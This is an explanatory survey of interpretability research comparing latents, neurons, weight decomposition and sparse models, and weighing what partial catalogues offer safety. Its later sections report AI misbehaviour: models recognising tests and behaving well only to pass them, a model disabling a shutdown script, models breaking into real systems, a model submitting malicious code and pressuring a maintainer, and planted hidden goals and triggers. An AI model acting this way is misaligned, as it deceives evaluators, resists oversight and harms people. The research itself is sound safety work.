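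The choice of text affects which latents get a description. In the Gemma 2 9B dictionary, 15 per cent of latents were never active in 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a collection of web text. The figure was 1 per cent for the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training data. Median detection scores were similar for the two collections, at 0.74 and 0.76. Latents were therefore about equally easy to describe on either collection, but the scores don't show that a description from one holds on the other.

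### What activates a latent and what it promotes

Even a perfect description of when a latent is active does not show what the latent does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it could help count sentences.

Some latents are much easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple theme, and its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore proposed intervention scoring, which measures how much easier it is to guess a latent's description after reading text the model wrote with the latent switched on. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high ones.

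Liu and colleagues compared the text that activates a latent with the words it promotes, using 215 latents in Gemma-2-2B that had good descriptions of both. The two expressed the same concept for 29 per cent of the latents and different but related concepts for 64 per cent. One latent in the related group responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The team found no connection for the other 7 per cent, including a latent for the word "progress" that promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

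The distinction between "same" and "related" is rather arbitrary. The team counted construction materials and "mortar" as the same concept, but legal citations and "statutes" as different ones. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the examples are a good reason to give every latent two descriptions, which adds to the work of checking.

### Searching and grouping

People also need to find the entries that matter. They can search Neuronpedia's descriptions for a concept, but only if they know what to look for. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI converted each description of a GPT-2 neuron into a vector that represents its meaning, grouped similar vectors, and had GPT-4 name each group.

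In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) turned this idea into a map with several levels of detail. Their software links latents with similar descriptions, follows random paths along the links, and keeps the most visited latents as landmarks for a coarser map. Selecting a landmark shows the latents around it. They applied it to 36,864 latents from the small open model SmolLM2, and in a cluster about punctuation they found a rare latent for dashes and list markers. They did not test whether the map helps other people find things.

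A map built from descriptions also contains their mistakes. The prompt used to describe SmolLM2's latents marked active tokens with double angle brackets, and several of the resulting descriptions include the brackets as if they were part of the text. The map therefore shows placeholder markers made of angle brackets as one of the model's concepts, though they probably came from the prompt. At least five other latents have nearly identical descriptions about decorative symbols in menus and lists. These latents could be duplicates, or they could differ in ways the descriptions don't capture.

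### The error rate of a full catalogue

Language models write the descriptions, score them, and often judge the scores. If they all miss the same kind of error, a wrong description can pass every test. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a second model disagreed with the first on 13 per cent of decisions about whether a description of a latent's effects was good enough, and on 20 per cent of decisions about how causes and effects were connected. Two researchers agreed with the first model on at least 92 per cent of the decisions about connections, but they checked only 40 latents.

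Nobody has measured the error rate of a catalogue with millions of entries, but Tian and colleagues found that 6 per cent of the well-described latents they tested missed at least half of the matching passages. At that rate, 30 million latents would have roughly 1.8 million misleading descriptions. The true number could be higher, because the test excluded rare latents and counted only one kind of error. Circuits are more prone to error because they combine several latents. If each description independently has a 6 per cent chance of being wrong, a circuit of ten latents has only a 54 per cent chance of having all its descriptions right.

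People could estimate the overall error rate fairly quickly by carefully checking the descriptions of 1,000 randomly chosen latents. At five minutes each, the checks would take 83 hours and would measure an error rate of 6 per cent to within about 1.5 percentage points. But they would not show which of the other 29,999,000 descriptions were wrong.

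## Would a different unit make the catalogue shorter?

Researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has, and the dictionary then leaves out part of the activations. Neurons have neither problem, because the architecture fixes their number and together they make up everything the feed-forward layers compute. If people could read neurons directly, they could describe a known list instead of searching for the catalogue's entries. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire, Anthropic and the research lab Transluce argued that the neurons of modern language models are much closer to being directly readable than the field had believed.

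### An exact count

The configuration files of open models give the number of layers and the number of neurons in each:

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 25,600 | 1,638,400 |

Both models use a newer kind of neuron, called SwiGLU, which has two input directions instead of one. If $g$ is the gate direction, $u$ the other direction and $h$ the vector that the layer reads, the neuron's activation is

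$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g^{\top}h)\,(u^{\top}h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its fixed output vector. $\mathrm{SiLU}(t)$ is close to $t$ when $t$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $t$ is large and negative, so the gate controls whether the neuron has much effect. With $g^{\top}h = 3$ and $u^{\top}h = 2$, the activation is about 5.7. Changing $u^{\top}h$ to −2 gives −5.7, while changing $g^{\top}h$ to −3 instead gives only −0.28.

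A strongly negative activation subtracts $w$, so it can have the opposite effect from a positive one, and it can occur on different text. Researchers call the two sides of a neuron its poles. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles. At the agent's price of $260,000 per million latents, describing and testing them all would cost about $850,000, roughly a ninth of the estimate for Haiku's 30 million latents.

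### The case against neurons

The older evidence seemed decisive against using neurons as the unit. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 for interpretability, and GPT-4's descriptions explained few of GPT-2 XL's neurons well. Most of the latents sampled from Claude 3 Sonnet correlated at most weakly with any neuron.

These results may not hold for a current model. Bricken and colleagues studied 512 neurons, and Qwen3-32B has 3,200 times as many, so it has far less need to use each neuron for several jobs. The correlations in Sonnet show that latents are not copies of neurons, but they don't show that neurons are uninterpretable. For example, if one neuron wrote the Golden Gate Bridge direction for English text, another for Japanese text and a third for pictures, none would correlate strongly with the latent for the bridge, yet all three would be easy to describe.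 This doesn't explain why randomly chosen latents in Sonnet also got better interpretability ratings than randomly chosen neurons.

Comparisons of circuits had a more technical flaw. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work had represented "neurons" by the output of the feed-forward layer, after its last matrix multiplication had already mixed them together. The activations just before that multiplication are a fairer choice, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

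The team compared neuron activations with layer outputs in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, where "The parents" takes "are" and "The parent" takes "is". They scored every unit on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced the others with their averages, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of layer outputs that did equally well.

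A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two prompts by a gradient, but it freezes the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps while computing that gradient. It also corrects the double counting that occurs when a neuron multiplies two values. If the values are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but each value times its gradient is also 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradients, so each value gets 3 and the total is 6.

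With this method, keeping only about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and removing those neurons destroyed it. Circuits of latents needed about as many units. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the same model and found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state. They could change the model's answer by manipulating these neurons.

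Subject–verb agreement is an easy case, though, and a small circuit doesn't show that its neurons are readable. A neuron that helps choose between "is" and "are" may do something unrelated on other text.

### Cammarata's essay

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, and now thinks that he and his colleagues misread their evidence for superposition.

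Part of that evidence was the car signal that spreads into dog neurons. Cammarata reports that nothing in later layers uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it. He now believes the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain.

He also retrained InceptionV1, the model in which both examples occurred. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data. If the original layer had been hard to interpret because superposition had packed too many features into too few neurons, a model of the same size should have been hard to interpret too. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one that covered many kinds of car, but they didn't combine unrelated things either. This is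 the strongest part of the essay, though it concerns a small image classifier.

For language models, the essay relies on what it calls preliminary audits. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The last group alone would contain between 66,000 and 131,000 poles.

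He thinks that when a neuron seems to have a second, unrelated function, that function usually developed from the first. Early in training, one neuron detected the letters "iy". It later extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". His tools also made some neurons appear to have unrelated functions when they didn't. This happened with a neuron for the Titanic because the tool examined only the text before each activation, while the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next.

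These examples are persuasive, but they also show how flexible "one job" is. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two. Cammarata says the 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one treats as a single thing. A Trump neuron, for example, also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people around Trump. He uses no fixed cutoff and prefers to judge each neuron by its own range of activity. The figure is therefore an expert's judgement and can't be compared directly with the 2023 scores, which came from other models and stricter rules.

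### Goodfire's measurements

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, each feed-forward layer divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. One further expert is always on.

In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. When the team kept the 320 most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They conclude that most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

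They then asked what each neuron does at those extremes. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones used it, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. Defining a neuron's job by these causes and effects works better than checking whether the passages that activate it look alike, since passages with nothing obvious in common can trigger the same computation. But this method can miss rare jobs. The top 3 per cent of a million tokens is 30,000 tokens, and a job that comes up on only one of them will barely affect the results. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

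Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be undone.
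- The judge could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because random text seldom comes close to matching the description. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95 per cent of both active and inactive passages. Out of 100,000 passages, it would pick 95 of the 100 active ones and 4,995 inactive ones. The simulation result is more impressive, because that test requires the right activation strength on each token and measures the effect on the model.

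### More neurons per token in larger models

Those sparsity figures all came from one model. In the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss to 23 open models and measured how many neurons had to be kept in each.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
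| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The number matters more than the share for anyone who wants to understand what a model does on a given prompt.

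The figure for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left the always-on expert untouched and excluded it from the calculation. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 per cent for the same loss.

inneratom-ai suspected that part of the apparent order might come from the router. If a router sends an expert only text about law, its neurons will look like specialists. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. Goodfire's model may be different, because its router pays much less attention to which token it is handling.

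The choice of test text is another weakness. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for results on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This is a fair request, because a main reason to study a model's internals is to predict what it will do on input nobody has tried.

### Counting effects instead of triggers

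In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested what a neuron adds to the model's output. A neuron adds the same vector $w$ whenever it is positive and $-w$ whenever it is negative, so it can respond to many kinds of text and still have only one or two effects. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the J-lens, a tool that translates a vector into words, and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

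In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B raises the score for "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An older automated description of when the neuron was active didn't mention "John".

The John neuron has one job by this standard, but it would have had two by the standard of 2023, because password cracking and the Bible share only the name. The 1 per cent is therefore not a more precise version of Cammarata's 2 to 4 per cent. It also counts cases rather than neurons, so it doesn't measure how many neurons mix concepts. A catalogue would have to list a neuron's triggers, which were already the hard part, as well as its effect.

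Neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers might shorten the list by grouping neurons from different layers by effect. But making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to that fact. Someone could describe all of these neurons correctly without listing the fact, because the fact depends on which neurons are active together.

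In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some of a model's information about harmfulness is evidently hard to get from a few well-chosen neurons.

### How researchers received the claims

*MIT Technology Review* gathered reactions to Cammarata's essay, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised them. Some readers were ecstatic, and one called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly.

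Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. His number isn't a measurement, and it doesn't strictly contradict the 90 per cent figure, because a neuron can have a recognisable job even if nobody knows how the model computes the neuron's output or uses it. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

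### Overlap outside the neurons

Even if a model's neurons were readable, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a well-trained model working near its capacity compresses features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in its neurons. She thinks that overlap everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

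The sizes of the residual stream and the neuron layers support her view that the stream needs compression more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 14,336 neurons of a single layer all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap even if every neuron has exactly one function. Across all layers, there are 112 neurons for each dimension.

If Linsefors is right, the results on neurons and on dictionaries can both be correct. Neurons would be a reasonable unit for the feed-forward layers, but researchers would still need something like a dictionary to describe what the residual stream carries between those layers. A list of Llama's 458,752 neurons also leaves out the attention heads.

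### Components of the weights

Latents and neurons both describe activations. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the model's weights, so it can treat attention and feed-forward layers in the same way. The first version was Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which one of its creators discusses in the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025).

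The idea is to write the weights as a sum of components, of which as few as possible are needed on any one input and each is as simple as possible. Storing the components in full is very expensive, since each is as large as the model. A thousand components for a model with 67 million parameters would take 67 billion numbers. The successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), therefore splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces, called subcomponents:

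$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is in its input and outputs that much of $u_c$. For example, the matrix that doubles the first entry of a vector and triples the second has two subcomponents, one for each entry. On the input $(1, 0)$, the tripling subcomponent has no effect and could be removed. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

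To find out which subcomponents an input needs, the method gives each one an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, and one with importance 0 gets an arbitrary strength. Training looks for subcomponents and importances that keep the model's output the same anyway, with as little total importance as possible.

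Testing with random strengths can miss a serious fault. Suppose 100 pairs of supposedly unimportant subcomponents cancel each other out, with one adding 5 to a logit and the other subtracting 5. Under random strengths, most of the errors offset one another, and the total is typically about 20. But switching off only the negative member of every pair would add 500. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) deal with this by choosing, during training, the strengths that damage the output most. They call the method adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD.

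The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders under standard training, and its subcomponents were about as interpretable and split less. In the attention layers, single subcomponents often spanned several heads. One pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is", which helps the model distinguish different uses of "it". The team also edited some of the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions, which is good evidence that the subcomponents' descriptions are accurate.

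Linsefors, who also worked on VPD, adds that the method found fewer live subcomponents in the feed-forward layers than those layers have neurons. This is striking for anyone who wants a short catalogue, because dictionaries almost always have more entries than there are neurons. It doesn't give one definite count, however, because subcomponents can be clustered into larger components. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely did so because the pieces were usually interpretable already. They also note that one would first have to accept that a real network has "ground truth" mechanisms to find.

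The model is also about 120 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. In a forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, but this has not yet been shown on such a model.

### Models built to be readable

Researchers can also train a model that has fewer connections to explain, instead of looking for better units in a finished model. In November 2025, a team at OpenAI led by Leo Gao trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron that reads from a residual stream with 2,000 dimensions would then have about two inputs, so a person could inspect both.

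The team wrote simple tasks about Python code and, for each task, removed every part of a model that it didn't need. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for it needed only two neurons and one attention head. The first neuron detected quotation marks of either kind, and the second was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the string. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

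For a given size, a model with fewer nonzero weights predicts text less well, and the team estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Larger models improved the balance between ability and readability, but the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Understanding a sparse model also does not by itself explain the ordinary models that people use. The team tried to link the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing one, but the results were preliminary.

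### What each unit leaves undescribed

| Unit | How many | What the list leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 30 million in Haiku's largest transcoder | Features without a latent, and everything the transcoder fails to reconstruct |
| Neurons | 1,638,400 in Qwen3-32B | Attention, and anything that depends on several neurons together |
| Weight subcomponents | Fewer than the neurons in the feed-forward layers of a small model | Which subcomponents form one mechanism |
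| Nonzero weights | Up to tens of millions in a readable model | Every model not trained this way |

Neurons make the shortest complete list for a large model, but much of the difficulty then becomes using the list. Haiku's transcoder has about 235 active latents per token, while the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons. This comparison makes the latents look better than they should, because a model makes many more errors when it runs on transcoders than when its weakest neurons are removed. Even so, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, so researchers would still have to pick out the few hundred neurons that matter for a given answer, as Arora and colleagues did for verbs.

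There are fewer connections between neurons than between latents, but still many. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, thousands of times fewer than the corresponding pairs of latents in Haiku's transcoder. Each pair has a fixed virtual weight that anyone can calculate exactly from the published parameters. But many of these weights may be interference, because neurons in different layers are connected through the same crowded residual stream.

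## What is a partial catalogue good for?

Nobody has a complete, checked list of a large language model's features and circuits, although anyone can list all the neurons of an open model. How much this matters depends on what the list is for. A few entries may be enough to explain why a model misbehaved in a particular case, but proving that it will never behave in a certain way would take a nearly complete list.

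### Enumerative safety

Developers mostly judge a model's safety by testing it. If a model answers a million randomly chosen prompts without a serious failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about three prompts in a million. That still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion prompts, and the estimate applies only to prompts like those in the test. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wanted a way to support stronger claims, such as that a model will never lie to or manipulate its users.

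His idea, which goes back to the paper on toy models of superposition, was to check the model's parts instead of its answers. The possible inputs are practically endless, but a model has a limited number of features. With a complete list, researchers could go through the features one by one and so cover, in some sense, everything the model does. Olah called the idea "vague" and "highly speculative". Researchers now call it enumerative safety, and its simplest version has three steps:

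1. List every feature of the model.
2. Find that none of them is dangerous.
3. Conclude that the model is safe.

Any capable model would fail the second step, because it could hardly recognise a fraudulent email or summarise *Othello* without a feature for deception. A workable version would have to show that the features for deception play no part in the circuits that produce the model's responses to users, which requires a list of circuits as well as features.

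### Why the argument fails for now

The first problem is coverage. Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If Claude 3 Sonnet has a billion, the 12 million live latents in its largest dictionary cover at most 1.2 per cent of them.

The missing features are also likely to include the ones that matter most. Suppose someone secretly trained a model to insert a security hole into code whenever its input contains a certain password. The password would hardly ever occur in the text used to train a dictionary, so a latent for it would barely reduce the autoencoder's training loss. A dictionary with 99 per cent of the model's features could easily lack the one for this password.

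Harmless features can also combine into harmful behaviour. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, objects to enumerative safety on these grounds, arguing that risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than single features. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Yet opening an account or posting a comment is part of many innocent tasks. Checking combinations would take far more work than checking single features, since the 235 latents active on a typical token in Haiku make about 2.1 million possible groups of three.

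Researchers also find and label features on ordinary text, but a promise that a model will never do something has to hold on every input, including ones an attacker designs. When Haiku read a request with scrambled spelling, its transcoder failed on nearly every word. testingthewaters would also test interpretability methods on glitch tokens, odd strings that make models behave erratically, and suggests that any explanation should be more informative about the model's behaviour than just reading the prompt.

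Even a complete list of features would leave out any tacit knowledge, which a model uses without representing it as a feature. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith therefore doubts that checking every feature is a good strategy if the strong feature hypothesis is false.

A partial catalogue can still show that a particular feature exists and affects the model's behaviour. Many practical tasks require no more than that.

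### Detecting a concept that has a name

A company that wants to detect when users have harmful intentions can train a linear probe on examples, or it can find and use the latents for harmful intent in a dictionary. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team compared the two approaches and published negative results for sparse autoencoders in 2025.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple probes detected harmful intent better than autoencoder latents did. The team had expected the latents to do better on unfamiliar data, but this prediction was mostly wrong. They expected it because a probe can use any pattern in the activations, including one that separates the training examples by accident, and a classifier that uses only a few interpretable latents should have less opportunity to do so. Autoencoders also did poorly at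 unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model.

Reconstruction errors and absorption could explain much of this. Probes also take less compute, since a probe needs one weighted sum per token and a dictionary with a million latents needs a million.

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his team had learned that autoencoders do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or manipulate. He called autoencoders "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model and need ideas.

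### Auditing a model for hidden problems

An audit is the second kind of task, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Marks and colleagues set up an audit by giving a model a hidden goal through further training. Teams of researchers who didn't know the goal then tried to find it. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded and some of them used interpretability tools productively. Nanda and colleagues count extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders.

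The exercise shows that an incomplete dictionary can help people find a problem nobody has described to them. It is weaker evidence about real audits, because the teams knew the model had a planted problem and could keep looking until they found it. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether the model is safe or the search was poor.

Auditors can narrow the search if they have a copy of the model from before the training in question. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had given hidden triggers, a broad tendency to misbehave, or a trait passed on through seemingly unrelated training data. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and it requires no dictionary.

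They also examined models from which hazardous cybersecurity knowledge had supposedly been removed. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through a mechanism that resembles a hidden trigger. A partial catalogue is well suited to this kind of finding because a few neurons can be enough to show that dangerous knowledge remains, although the catalogue can't prove that such knowledge is gone.

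### When a model knows it is being tested

Perhaps the most useful application so far needed no catalogue. When Anthropic ran its usual pre-release tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic corrected for this with a steering vector. In the version that Nanda describes, the researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt that told it that it was in a test and on one that told it that it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model took the real tests:

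$$h' = h - c\,(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{user}})$$

where $c$ sets the strength. With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. The true rate could be higher, because the correction was only partial, or lower, because pushing a model's activations in any direction may change its behaviour in other ways. But the original result of zero was clearly misleading, and the tests could not have shown that by themselves.

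Sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector here, which was disappointing because they were supposed to find cleaner directions for concepts.

Sometimes researchers don't need the activations either. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down partway through a series of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and found it confused, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

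### Investigating the incidents of 2026

The need for such investigations grew in 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

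In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that his team has invested heavily in explaining incidents like these. The explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of the context led to its decision. The relevant concepts, such as "simulation" or "real person", are few and easy to name, so researchers can look for them directly.

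In a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 attacked a software project. The institute replayed the test and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, so a mistaken belief that nobody would be harmed can't be the whole explanation for the attacks. The institute got this evidence by changing the prompt, which required no access to the model's internals.

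Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations, but suppressing the models' awareness of the test might.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the model's own vocabulary as its list of concepts, so it needs no trained dictionary and no concept chosen in advance. Anthropic announced it in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*.

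The lens estimates which words an activation vector makes the model more likely to say. To build it for layer $\ell$, researchers calculate how a small change in the activation vector $h_{\ell}$ would change the vector $h_L$ at the end of the network. These rates of change form a matrix, called a Jacobian, and the researchers average it over many tokens of text:

$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_{\ell}}\right]$$

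To read a new activation vector, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, which are rescaling and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_{\ell}\,h_{\ell})$$

Suppose adding one unit of some direction at a middle layer raises the score for "Texas" by 2 in one passage and by 4 in another, an average of 3. Ignoring the rescaling, if a new activation vector contains half a unit of that direction, the lens adds 1.5 to the score. On the Dallas prompt, a lens that works well should therefore show "Texas" at a middle layer, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

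Anthropic's researchers used this tool to find a small, changing set of unspoken words that name the concepts a model is reasoning with. These words were not just copies of the input or predictions of the next token. Someone monitoring a model can read them without deciding beforehand what to look for.

The average is a crude summary, since the effect of a direction can differ a lot from one passage to the next. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some tokens contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, clusters the activations at each layer, calculates a matrix for each cluster, and learns a weight for each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The result is still a single matrix per layer, and in their tests it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably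 than the original lens.

A more basic limit is that the lens can detect only what the vocabulary has words for. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes the concepts the model actually thinks with from the space of directions the lens picks out, which is only meant to approximate them. If a model keeps something like a program's loop counter, or has a tendency that it never puts into words, the lens may well miss it. The lens is useful for noticing that a model is thinking about tests or deception, but finding no sign of such thoughts doesn't prove they are absent.

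### Two teams change their aims

Google DeepMind's team announced on 1 December 2025 that it had given up the goal of near-complete reverse engineering and would instead work on specific safety problems, using whatever method was simplest. A few months earlier, Robert Wiblin had summarised an interview with Nanda by saying that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

Nanda and colleagues give reasons from their own experience. They had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and measuring reconstruction error against sparsity. They could lower the error, but they didn't know how much that helped, or how low it had to be for a dictionary to be useful. They learned far more once they tried to use the dictionaries. They now recommend choosing a "proxy task", which stands in for the real goal and can be measured on current models. Capable models had also begun to show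 behaviours worth studying, such as awareness of being tested, and the team thought very powerful AI might arrive fairly soon.

They claim that the field had put too much effort into complete reverse engineering compared with other work. They don't rule out that it could work with more time, and they don't want everyone to stop trying.

Anthropic's team, long the main group pursuing the ambitious programme, described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on understanding models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. It has now shifted its priorities substantially towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

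One reason to want even a partial catalogue is that models reveal less in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers may therefore have to monitor activations as well. Another reason is that there are more and more incidents to investigate. Lindsey also wants to understand how training affects behaviour in new situations, because alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

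These are mainly reasons to do other work first. DeepMind's team went further and judged that near-complete reverse engineering was still far out of reach. Its negative results with autoencoders partly support that view.

### The case for a complete account

Amodei made the best-known case for the ambitious programme in 2025. He compared its goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He argued that asking a model about such tendencies is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. If researchers could see all of a model's dangerous knowledge and every way to trick the model into revealing it, they might block all the tricks systematically instead of discovering them one at a time.

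He expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and feared that very powerful AI might arrive sooner. Anthropic's official target, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, was more modest. Detecting most problems doesn't require a complete catalogue, so the company's change of focus fits this target better than it fits the scan.

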